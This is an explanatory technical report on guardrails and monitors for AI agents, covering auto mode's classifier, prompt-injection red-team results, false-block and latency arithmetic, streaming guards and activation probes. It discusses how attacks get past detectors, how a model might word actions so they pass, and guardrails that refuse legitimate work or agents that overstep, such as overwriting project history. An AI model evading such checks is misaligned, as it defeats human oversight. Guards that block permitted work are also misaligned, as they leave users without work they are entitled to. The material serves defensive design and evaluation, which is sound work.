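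The detector warns the main model to distrust the text and return to what the user asked for. An attack has to get past the detector, influence the main model despite any warning and lead to an action that the classifier accepts. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than defeating either check alone. If each check independently missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both. The real figure could be higher, because an attack that reads like an ordinary instruction may also lead to an ordinary-looking action. Anthropic's March report doesn't give error rates for the detector alone.

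Work that passes between agents needs further checks. When a coordinator gives a task to another agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything in it looks as if the user authorised it. The classifier checks the task before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It then checks each of that agent's actions and reviews them all together when the agent finishes, in case the agent followed instructions planted in something it read. If this review finds a problem, the harness adds a warning to the agent's results instead of discarding them.

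### Changes since March 2026

Several of the changes that Anthropic announced in August give the classifier information that was missing from its restricted view. The harness now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also has rules about which data may go to public, private and trusted destinations, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another.

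These facts come from the harness, so they don't expose the classifier to everything in a tool result. Developers can also attach their own notes to a result for the classifier to read. For the physiotherapy assistant, the harness could look up the recipient and add "this address belongs to the user's employer" without passing on the rest of her contacts. The classifier can still lack relevant facts. According to Anthropic's October documentation, it usually treats a code repository as private unless the name, host or something in the conversation indicates otherwise. If the agent runs a command to find out, the classifier doesn't receive the output.

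In March, auto mode gave the main model the reason for each block. In most sessions since version 2.1.208, it gives only a fixed notice that the classifier blocked the action. StepGuard also withholds its reasoning. Without the reason, the main model has less information to help it find an acceptable alternative, but also less about how to word an action so that it passes. If the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, auto mode blocks the action.

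Anthropic has also widened the use of auto mode, which began as a trial for Team customers and became the default on several paid plans in August. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By December, the newest edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the normal starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, from version 2.1.283. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

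### Outside tests

Two outside firms worked with Anthropic to test auto mode in 2026, and Anthropic published the results in its August announcement. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

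The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both groups of attacks. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old miss rate on this group was also 12%, the new one would be about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). So the improvement doesn't come only from memorising the attacks Apollo shared. Anthropic warns that 7% doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The announcement doesn't report whether the new version also blocks more harmless actions, and it gives no new result for the March test on real overeager actions, where the miss rate was 17%.

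Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic didn't have access to the scenarios. Trajectory Labs ran each company's models in that company's own coding agent, both with and without the agent's automatic checks. In Codex, OpenAI's agent, the mode with checks is called Auto-review.

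| Models and agent | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These results reflect the main models more than the guardrails. If the 0.09% is an average over the three Claude models in the table, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how much it adds. Codex's checks stopped far more attacks, reducing successes from 137 to 42 out of 720, because GPT-5.6 Sol was much easier to mislead. The test can't show which company's guardrail is better, since each worked with a different main model.

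The zero success rate is also less precise than it looks. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, no successes would suggest a true rate below about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are likely to turn out alike, and counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises the plausible limit to about 4%.

The test conditions don't clearly favour Claude. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model from the same family, and ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting but the Claude models at a lower one. However, it gave both agents the same basic browser tools, without the extra protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI's model did worse on tasks that used a browser through screenshots. The versions tested date from July 2026, and OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

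The programmer Simon Willison welcomed auto mode as an improvement on constant approval prompts, but asked for more independent confirmation of the injection result. Later that month, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. A perfect score on 72 prepared scenarios therefore doesn't mean that auto mode can withstand an attack designed specifically for it.

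## How delay and errors add up over a task

A check that takes a tenth of a second, or stops one harmless call in 250, causes little trouble on a single call. But an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and the total delay and the expected number of harmless calls stopped both grow with the number of checks.

### Total time

A blocking check must finish before the next step can start. If all of a task's checks are blocking and nothing runs in parallel, the total time is

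T = Σ mᵢ + Σ sⱼ + Σ gₖ,

where mᵢ is the time of the i-th run of the main model, sⱼ the time of the j-th tool call and gₖ the time of the k-th check. The physiotherapy task has five model runs, four tool calls and up to ten checks. If each check takes 95 ms, the ten add 0.95 s. If each takes 600 ms, they add 6 s.

Whether Maria would notice the delay depends on how long the rest of the task takes. In *SAFETY SENTRY*'s tests, an agent running on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 s per step. Five model runs at that speed take almost 19 s, and four one-second tool calls would bring the total to about 23 s. The faster checks would lengthen the task by 4% and the slower ones by 26%.

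The same slow check becomes a burden on a long task. A coding agent that made 200 tool calls would spend two minutes waiting for 600 ms checks, or four minutes if the developer also ran the check on every tool result.

### How long one check takes

Published times for a single check range from a fraction of a millisecond to more than a second. The shortest times in the table below come from *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), which timed pattern matching and simple repairs to tool calls. *AgentRedBench* (2026) introduces AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that scans tool results for planted instructions. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes ARBITER, a guard model that writes out the cases for "safe" and "unsafe" before it decides. The A40 and H100 are Nvidia chips, and the H100 is much faster.

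| Check | Hardware | One check | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and simple repairs | Not stated | 0.11 to 0.26 ms | 1 to 3 ms |
| AgentRedGuard | One processor core, no GPU | 39 ms (median) | 0.39 s |
| Uber's guard model, in the model comparison | Uber's own servers | 95 ms (median) | 0.95 s |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | A40 | 0.15 s | 1.5 s |
| StepGuard, 4B | Not stated | 0.60 s | 6.0 s |
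| ARBITER | H100 | 0.66 s | 6.6 s |
| SAFETY SENTRY's guard | A40 | 1.57 s | 15.7 s |

Most of these rows are risky to compare because they used different hardware. Two comparisons on identical chips are more reliable, and both suggest that longer guard answers add much more delay. On the A40, Llama Guard 3 wrote about 3 tokens, while SAFETY SENTRY's guard wrote about 78, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user, and took ten times as long. On the same H100, ARBITER took 0.664 s, also ten times as long as the 0.067 s for a guard without written reasoning.

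The main model can't read a tool result until AgentRedGuard has checked it, so the check's delay counts towards T. Four results at 39 ms each would add only 0.16 s to Maria's task. That small total is a better reason not to worry about the delay than the one *AgentRedBench* gives, which is that users won't perceive it because the check runs between the tool and the main model, outside the user's turn.

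A larger guard model isn't always slower. When Pal and colleagues compared models for Uber's guardrail, they got these median times:

| Model | Median time | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49% to 67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 95 ms | 99% to 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96% to 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77% to 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85% to 93% |

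The deployed model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which helps explain why it was faster than models a quarter of its size. The fastest model was only 14 ms faster and blocked far more legitimate requests. Uber wanted 90% of calls to finish within 100 ms. Models available only through OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers couldn't meet this target consistently because of delays on the network and in the providers' systems.

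### Slow checks

The 0.95 s estimate for ten checks assumes that each check takes the median time, but a few slow checks can account for most of the delay. The ten invented checks that illustrated the median at the start had a median of 21 ms. Multiplying that by ten gives 210 ms, but the checks took 631 ms in total because one of them took 400 ms. To predict the total delay, a developer needs the average time per check, which can be multiplied by the number of checks. Many papers don't report it.

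A task with many checks is also likely to include a slow one. By definition, one check in ten takes longer than the P90. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

In Uber's later serving tests, 90% of the guard's calls finished within about 60 ms, but Pal and colleagues found that the slowest 1% took more than 100 ms once the load reached 30 requests per second. Uber runs two checks per request, so about one request in 50 would include one of these slow checks. If slow checks occurred independently, an agent that runs 100 checks per task would have at least one in about 63% of its tasks. In practice, slow checks probably cluster when the server is busy, so fewer tasks would be affected but each of those would lose more time.

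### Measurements over whole tasks

StepGuard checks each tool call before it runs. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this slows an agent on AgentDojo. Each check took 599.9 ms on average and the agent made 4.22 calls per task, so the guard added 2.53 s to each task. This was 7.24% of the total time, which implies that an average task took about 35 s.

ShieldAgent took 896.3 ms per check but ran more often, at 5.86 times per task, which added up to 5.25 s, or 12.04% of the task's duration. The extra checks may come from its false blocks, since an agent that tries again makes another call that the guard has to check. If so, the number of checks in the formula depends partly on the guard's mistakes.

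The 7.24% figure would be higher for a faster agent. *ToolFence* (2026) also timed agents on AgentDojo, using 200 cases and a different main model. The undefended agent took only 6.31 s per task, so StepGuard's 2.53 s would be 40% of its time. ToolFence compares each call with a plan of what the task permits and consults a model only when the call doesn't match. It raised the average time per task to 10.3 s. CaMeL, a defence in which a model repeatedly writes code for a restricted interpreter to run, raised it to 81.7 s.

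Robots show a similar range. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, ran six guardrails on an agent that does household tasks in a simulator. They recorded how long each guardrail itself took per task, leaving out the agent's planning and the simulator:

| Guardrail | How it decides | Time per safe task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Compares text and the state of the room with fixed rules | 0.00 s |
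| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One call to a model trained for the purpose | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts written safety rules to each scene | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | Several models debate the instruction | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every small movement | 22.81 s |

The researchers classify both RoboGuard and RoboSafe as rule-based, so that label is a poor guide to speed. The slow designs are the ones that call a large model, especially if they call it many times.

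In the same benchmark, false blocks can make a guardrail look fast. Wang and colleagues also divided the total time with each guardrail by the time without one. One version of EMBGuard scored 0.96, meaning the robot took slightly less time with the guardrail than without it. The average includes tasks that the guardrail stopped early, and since all of these tasks were safe, any time saved this way came from refusing legitimate work. With RoboSafe, the agent took 4.45 times as long as it did without a guardrail, even though RoboSafe blocked 91% of the safe instructions. A fair comparison would include only the tasks that the agent finished both with and without the guardrail.

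### Time to first token and time to verdict

Papers often report time to first token, which is the delay before a model begins its answer. For a chatbot this is a reasonable measure, because the user can start reading at once. A guard that explains itself before deciding gives its verdict at the end, and the harness has to wait for that. The time to a verdict is roughly

V ≈ F + N × p,

where F is the time to first token, N the number of tokens in the answer and p the time per token.

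*AgentDoG 1.5* reports all three quantities but not their combination. Its guard reads the whole task once, just before the reply. These are the averages on ClawSafety, the set of harmful financial tasks, with the time to verdict worked out from the formula:

| Guard | First token | Time per token | Tokens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.077 s | 0.0116 s | 3.3 | 0.11 s |
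| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 0.097 s | 0.0109 s | 8.0 | 0.18 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 0.180 s | 0.0148 s | 366.5 | 5.6 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 0.288 s | 0.0208 s | 408.6 | 8.8 s |

The larger AgentDoG takes about four times as long as Llama Guard 3 to produce its first token and almost 80 times as long to reach its verdict. On AgentHazard, where it wrote 493 tokens on average, the same calculation gives 10.5 s. The paper calls the delay practical, citing a first token within a second and a few hundredths of a second for each further token. Both figures are accurate, but Maria would still wait about nine seconds for a reply the assistant had already drafted.

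The paper's main argument for a single check is that checking every tool call would slow a long task. One 8.8 s check takes as long as about 15 StepGuard checks, so on these figures the single check would save time only in tasks with more than about 15 tool calls, and the average AgentDojo task has about four.

However, the two teams measured their guards on different systems. StepGuard and the larger AgentDoG both have about 4 billion parameters, but StepGuard took about 3 ms per token (0.6 s for 195.5 tokens) and AgentDoG took almost 21 ms. Most of that sevenfold difference probably comes from the hardware and the software that ran the models. One AgentDoG check uses only about as many tokens as two StepGuard checks. On equal hardware, a single check before the reply could well be faster for Maria's four-call task, although it would come too late to stop the message to her manager.

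### False blocks over a long task

If a guard wrongly blocks a share f of harmless items, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The table applies this to false-block rates of 0.4% (auto mode), 1% and 3.6% (Uber's guard on its benchmark).

| False-block rate | 10 checks | 100 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 55% |
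| 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 31% | 97% | More than 99% |

A guard that wrongly blocks one harmless call in 250 would interrupt a third of tasks with 100 checks and more than half of those with 200. To interrupt fewer than 5% of tasks with 200 checks, it could block only about one harmless call in 3,900. Uber's guard can have a higher false-block rate because it runs only twice per request. At 3.6% per check, the chance of a false block is 7% per request.

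Misses accumulate in the same way, but only over dangerous actions, so a guard that catches most of these actions can still let at least one through in most sessions that contain several. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If an agent attempted five such actions during a long session, and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 61%.

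### How many blocks are correct

Dangerous calls are rare in ordinary use, so even a low false-block rate can produce more false blocks than correct ones. Let π be the share of calls that are dangerous, d the share of those that the guard catches and f its false-block rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Auto mode's classifier blocks 83% of dangerous calls (d) and 0.4% of safe ones (f). If 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous, then in 1,000 calls it would correctly block 0.83 on average and wrongly block about 4, so only about 17% of its blocks would be correct. If 1 call in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% would be correct.

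Catching more dangerous calls would barely raise the share of blocks that are correct. A classifier that caught every dangerous call would raise it from 17% to 20%, while one that halved its false-block rate would raise it to 29%. Uncertainty about the 17% miss rate therefore has little effect on this share. It depends far more on how many calls are dangerous in the first place, which developers rarely know.

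Detectors with good test scores have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection. At its chosen threshold, 89.3% of alerts from the best-known type of detector would be correct if one text in ten were an attack, but only 7.0% would be correct if one in a thousand were. In the *StepShield* (2026) test, an agent went wrong in 8.1% of cases, much more than most companies would expect. About 60% of the alerts from a language model judge were correct, compared with 9% for a pattern-based guard that flagged 78% of harmless cases. Patterns take almost no time to run, but a guard like this would lose far more time by interrupting work than it saved by running quickly.

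The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the kind of harmless work the agent does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, 7.6% of the detector's alerts were correct. That share rose to 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and fell to 3.9% when they were all deliberately difficult. A developer whose agent routinely deletes files and sends money should expect a share closer to 3.9%.

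A guard can be worth running even if most of its blocks are mistaken. In the example with 1,000 calls, the developer accepts four false blocks to prevent most of the damage from one dangerous call. That is worthwhile if the call would have deleted a company's database and a false block delays the task by only a few seconds. But if the harness asks the user about every block, the trade is a bad one, because people who find that five out of six warnings are wrong will probably start approving calls without reading the warnings.

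### The cost of a refusal

If the harness ended the task at every block, a 0.4% false-block rate would cause a third of harmless tasks with 100 checks to fail, and the agent might leave some of them half done. If the harness instead returns the refusal to the main model, the model can try another way. Anthropic says a false block in auto mode usually leads to a single retry.

A retry takes at least one more run of the main model and one more check, or about 4.4 s with the 3.75 s step and 600 ms check used earlier. A task with 100 checks would have 0.4 false blocks on average, so retries would add an average of less than 2 s per task. Some retries take much longer. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guard that sends feedback to the agent until it has a safe plan or reaches a limit. The average step rose from 1.88 s to 6.98 s, including the guard's own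 time and the agent's revisions, and the extra time in the slowest case was 24.17 s.

The saving depends on how often the agent finds another way. If it recovers from a share r of false blocks, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a false block spoils the task is

1 − (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ.

In a task with 100 checks and a 0.4% false-block rate per check, recovering from 90% of false blocks cuts the share of spoiled tasks from 33% to 4%, while recovering from 40% cuts it only to 21%.

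Anthropic says the agent usually finds an alternative after a block but doesn't give a rate, and other teams' results are less encouraging. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two versions of a guard model that reads a written policy before each call that would change something, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main model. The two versions had false-block rates of 4.3% and 8.2%, and recovery rates of only 39% and 41%. Fixed rules for the same policy made no false blocks, and the agent recovered from all three correct blocks, although three cases are too few to conclude much. In *AgentGuard* (2026), guardrails caused a coding agent to leave some feasible, harmless work undone in 55 of 300 runs. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is that agents give up too early after a guardrail stops them.

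StepGuard's results are more encouraging. In tests on single verdicts, it wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe items. At that rate, 4.22 independent checks per task would produce at least one false block in 64% of AgentDojo tasks. Yet the agent completed 90.7% of the tasks with StepGuard and 89.7% without it. The ordinary calls in AgentDojo are probably easier to judge than the test items, and the agent may have worked around many of the blocks.

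Explaining a denial helps the main model recover, but perhaps not by much. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared denials with and without feedback. Feedback raised recoveries from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions and reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. The share of tasks completed rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. Recovery rates are low partly because a guardrail should deny some actions permanently. An agent can meet a missing requirement by looking up a customer or asking for confirmation, but it shouldn't find a way around a real prohibition.

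### When mistakes are not independent

The formulas for accumulated errors assume that mistakes are independent, but guards tend to repeat the same mistake. This changes who is affected by false blocks and how badly.

Some kinds of action set off a guard almost every time. *Parallax* (2026) tested a stricter configuration on 50 legitimate actions, and it blocked 18 of them. A classifier in that configuration caused 14 of the blocks, all on writing files, deleting files, sending email and making web requests. It labelled these actions as prompt injection with a confidence of 1.00, because it was trained on malicious text rather than agents' actions. Maria's assistant needs to send a message and submit a web form, and with this classifier it might fail at both every time. An assistant that only summarised documents would rarely have trouble. StepGuard has a milder form of the same weakness,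 since harmless uses of sensitive tools were the largest group of its false alarms.

If a guard handles a user's language badly, its error rate can be higher at every check in every task that user runs. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards on translated requests. Among models with at least 12 billion parameters, every significant change was an increase in false blocks. The significant losses in detection were all in models with fewer than 10 billion.

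The share of tasks with a false block depends on how the errors are spread across tasks, as well as on the overall rate. Suppose a company's agents run tasks with 100 checks each, and the overall false-block rate is 0.4%. If the errors are independent, about 33% of tasks have at least one false block. Now suppose that 95% of tasks never have a false block and the other 5% have a rate of 8%. The overall rate is still 0.4%, but only about 5% of tasks have any false blocks, and those tasks average eight each. A few users would find the agent unusable, even though the guard would seem almost perfect to most. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors, counts the clean AgentDojo tasks in which a detector flagged at least one tool result, so it doesn't rely on the independence formula. A developer could do the same with real traffic and also count the blocks per task.

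Misses also cluster within a session. If auto mode's classifier treats "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history, as in Anthropic's example, it will probably make the same mistake later in the session. The chance of at least one miss in five dangerous actions would then be lower than 61%, but a session with one miss would probably have several.

Errors can repeat when an agent retries a blocked call, because the guard may judge the same call again. When the guardrail in *LEANGUARD* gave no feedback, the smallest model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. Feedback reduced this to 1.4. Auto mode has a limit of three blocks in a row. If false blocks were independent, three consecutive harmless calls would reach that limit about once in 16 million times. But if the agent keeps proposing nearly the same harmless action and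 the classifier keeps misjudging it for the same reason, a single misunderstanding is enough to reach it. If nobody is there to answer, auto mode then ends the session with the task unfinished.

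## Ways to reduce the delay and what each gives up

A blocking check adds its full duration to a task. Developers can reduce the total delay by overlapping checks with other work, making most checks faster or skipping some of them. Every method gives up something, usually protection or accuracy.

### Parallel checks

If a check takes g seconds and the main model's next run takes m seconds, running the check first takes g + m seconds in total. Running them in parallel takes only as long as the slower one, max(g, m). With the 600 ms check and 3.75 s model run used earlier, the total falls from 4.35 s to 3.75 s, so the check adds no delay.

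Running a check in parallel with the model reduces the delay, but the agent may act before the check finishes. OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input checks this way by default. OpenAI warns that by the time a check finds a violation, the model may already have used tokens or run tools. The SDK then stops the run with an error, but this can't undo an email the agent has already sent. Developers can instead make the model wait for the check by setting `runInParallel` to false.

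A tool can start before the verdict only if the check takes longer than the main model's first run. A 600 ms check would normally finish well before a 3.75 s run, so the problem would appear mainly when the guard's server was overloaded. A developer who tested the agent under light load might never notice it.

Whether a step can safely overlap with its check depends on what happens if the step fails the check. If q is the probability that the check will correctly stop the step, and L is the harm that remains if the step has already started, overlapping causes an average harm of qL and saves at most g seconds. When the assistant reads the doctor's email, L is little more than wasted computation. When it sends the message to Maria's manager, L is the disclosure itself, and a verdict that arrives afterwards can't prevent it. Reading can therefore overlap with a check, but an irreversible action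 has to wait for one. The clinic search also has to wait, because its query leaves the assistant and may name the diagnosis.

The harness can keep much of the saving and still follow this rule. It lets the main model run during a check on its input, but holds any tool call or reply until the verdict arrives. For the physiotherapy task, with ten 600 ms checks and one-second tool calls, the delays would be:

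| Item checked | What can run during the check | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's request | The main model's first run | None |
| The call to read the email | The reading itself | None |
| The four tool results | The main model's next run | None |
| The search, the booking form and the message to the manager | Nothing | 1.8 s |
| The final reply | Nothing | 0.6 s |

Running the checks at the same time as the main model reduces the delay they add from 6 s to 2.4 s. But if the check on a tool result finds a planted instruction, the harness has to discard the model run that read it and start another, which takes another 3.75 s. Overlapping also means a privacy filter can't keep Maria's date of birth from the company that runs the main model, because the model receives the email before the filter has finished.

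### Staged checks

A staged check sends every item through a fast first stage and only the suspicious ones through a slower second stage. If the stages take t₁ and t₂, and the first stage escalates a share p of the items, the expected time is

E = t₁ + p × t₂.

Auto mode's classifier works this way. Its fast stage flags 8.5% of harmless calls and, because nearly all calls are harmless, escalates about the same share of all calls. Anthropic doesn't give times for the two stages, so this example assumes 0.2 s for the fast stage and 3 s for the reasoning stage. The expected time per call is 0.2 + 0.085 × 3 = 0.455 s. Over 100 calls, that is about 46 s, compared with 300 s if every call went straight to the reasoning stage.

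On these assumptions, 91.5% of calls wait 0.2 s and the rest wait 3.2 s, so no call waits the average time. If escalations are independent, a task with ten checks has a 59% chance of at least one 3.2 s wait.

The second stage can also add less delay than its input length suggests, because it can reuse work from the first. Before a language model writes anything, it processes its whole input and computes a set of intermediate values for each token. These values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can store them and reuse them for any later input that begins the same way. Auto mode's two stages read the same text and differ only in the final instruction. If the input were 10,000 tokens long and the final instruction 100, the second stage would have to process only about 1% of its input. It would still have to write out its reasoning, which the stored values can't speed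 up.

Storing works only if both stages use the same model, so a developer can't combine it with a smaller first-stage model. Staging also reduces detection somewhat, as auto mode's higher miss rate with both stages shows.

### Checks on streamed text

A guard that needs the complete text can't check a streamed reply before the user starts reading it. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that checks each token as it arrives and keeps its earlier computations, so it never reprocesses the reply. An ordinary guard that reprocessed all the text so far after every 32 tokens would process 480 tokens to check a 160-token reply. The streaming version flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, to prevent isolated false alarms.

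To train it, the Qwen team needed to know where each harmful reply first became harmful. They cut the replies off after each token and had several models continue them. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge model also classified the text so far as unsafe.

Guardrails are somewhat less accurate when they read only part of a reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports an average loss of about two F1 points. On English replies, the largest streaming model scored 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete text. In about 86% of 813 test replies, the first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm. The model was slower on text that included a reasoning model's thinking steps, where it detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of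 cases.

When the user sees a response as it is being written, a guard can flag the right sentence and still be too late. Suppose a company's support agent begins to write, "The account holder lives at 14 Mill Lane." A guard that waits for a disclosure can't flag the sentence until the address begins, and by then the user may have read "14 Mill".

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by predicting harm before it appears. They generated 16 continuations of each partial reply in their training data, had a safety model score them and averaged the scores. They trained their guard, StreamGuard, to predict that average, so it could give "The account holder lives at" a high score before any of the address appeared.

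StreamGuard's 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6% of the same 813 harmful replies by the end of the sentence where the harm began, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's streaming model of the same size flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the harmless replies in a test designed to provoke false alarms. StreamGuard's improvement is modest, and a user could have read almost all of the harmful sentence even when a guard flagged it by the end. The guards in this study took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision, less time than an 8-billion-parameter main model needed to write its next token.

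A program can avoid showing unchecked text by holding back one sentence at a time. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a guard that checks each sentence while the main model writes the next one, and releases only checked sentences to the user. They estimated the delay for an average reply of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, with 36 ms per check:

| Method | Added delay | What the user can see before a verdict |
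|---|---|---|
| Check the complete reply once | 36 ms | Nothing, if the program holds the reply back |
| Stop after each chunk and check it | 576 ms | Nothing |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 36 ms | Nothing |

The overlap works as long as a chunk takes longer to write than to check. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 ms to write a chunk, so only the last check causes delay. At 320 tokens per second, it takes about 31 ms, so the checks fall slightly behind and the total delay rises to 102.5 ms.

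These figures measure when the reply finishes, but users also care when it starts. At 40 tokens per second, the user would wait about 0.29 s for the first checked sentence and just over 4 s for the complete reply. Without a check, the first word would appear almost as soon as the model wrote it.

SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within their first two sentences, averaged over five tests. One test comes from the same dataset as SentGuard's training examples. On the other four, it averaged 90.7%, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard's streaming model.

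The guard's false-positive rate was 7.41%, and 15.2% on the worst test. A safe reply counts as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point, so a reply with 16 chunks has 16 chances to be wrongly flagged. The user may then get only part of an answer, with no explanation. The tests contain many borderline conversations, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

Streaming mainly helps with the final reply. The harness can't send the message to Maria's manager until the main model has finished writing it, so no part of it goes out early. A guard could still start checking the message while the model writes it, leaving only the last sentence to check at the end. But the guard would have to be able to revise its earlier verdicts, because a later sentence can make an earlier one revealing.

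### Reading the main model's activations

The methods so far all run a separate guard model. A probe instead uses work that the main model has already done. As the main model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. By one estimate, for a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

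That estimate comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the second generation of Anthropic's defence against people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first tried a staged check with two ordinary classifiers. The smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the larger classifier would use to check everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that average, so any large further saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

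In the final system, a probe scores every exchange as the main model writes. To keep a single odd token from triggering it, the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and use a running average in operation. When the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. This improves detection because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

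Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares the system with earlier designs. One attack exposed a serious weakness by obtaining detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
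|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe system uses about one-fortieth of the computation that the single classifier does. The first-generation paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. If the single classifier adds the same percentage, the probe system adds less than 1%.

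The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the first-generation paper, but their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%. The probe system also refused more ordinary traffic than the two-classifier design it replaced. It appeared more secure, with one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts compared with five in 569,000 for the two classifiers, but that difference could easily be chance.

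These figures measure computation, and the paper doesn't report the delay. In the formula for staged checks, a probe makes t₁ almost zero. If 5.5% of cases are escalated and the second stage takes the same assumed 3 s, the expected time would be about 0.17 s.

Using a probe requires access to the main model's activations, which a developer who reaches the model through a company's servers normally doesn't have. Kavumba and colleagues note that a probe fits only the model it was trained on, so each new version of the main model needs a new probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. They trained and tested it on weapons-related text, so their results don't show whether a probe could tell if Maria's diagnosis belongs in a particular message.

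### Model choice and hosting

Uber's 30-billion-parameter guard model took 95 ms, while one with 8 billion parameters took 170 ms. The larger model is a mixture of experts, like OpenAI's Privacy Filter, so it does less arithmetic per token than the smaller one, which uses all its parameters for every token.

The larger model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, and an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model took a similar 81 ms, which supports this explanation. But the time doesn't depend only on the number of active parameters. Qwen3-VL-30B, which has a similar design to Uber's model, took 150 ms. Some of the difference may be because Uber ran its chosen model with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and are faster to process.

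A mixture of experts saves time but not memory. The server has to keep all 30 billion parameters loaded, because any token may use any of the experts. At 8 bits each, the parameters take about 30 gigabytes, compared with 8 for the smaller model. That much memory is reasonable for a company with a steady stream of requests, but rarely for a guard that has to run on a laptop.

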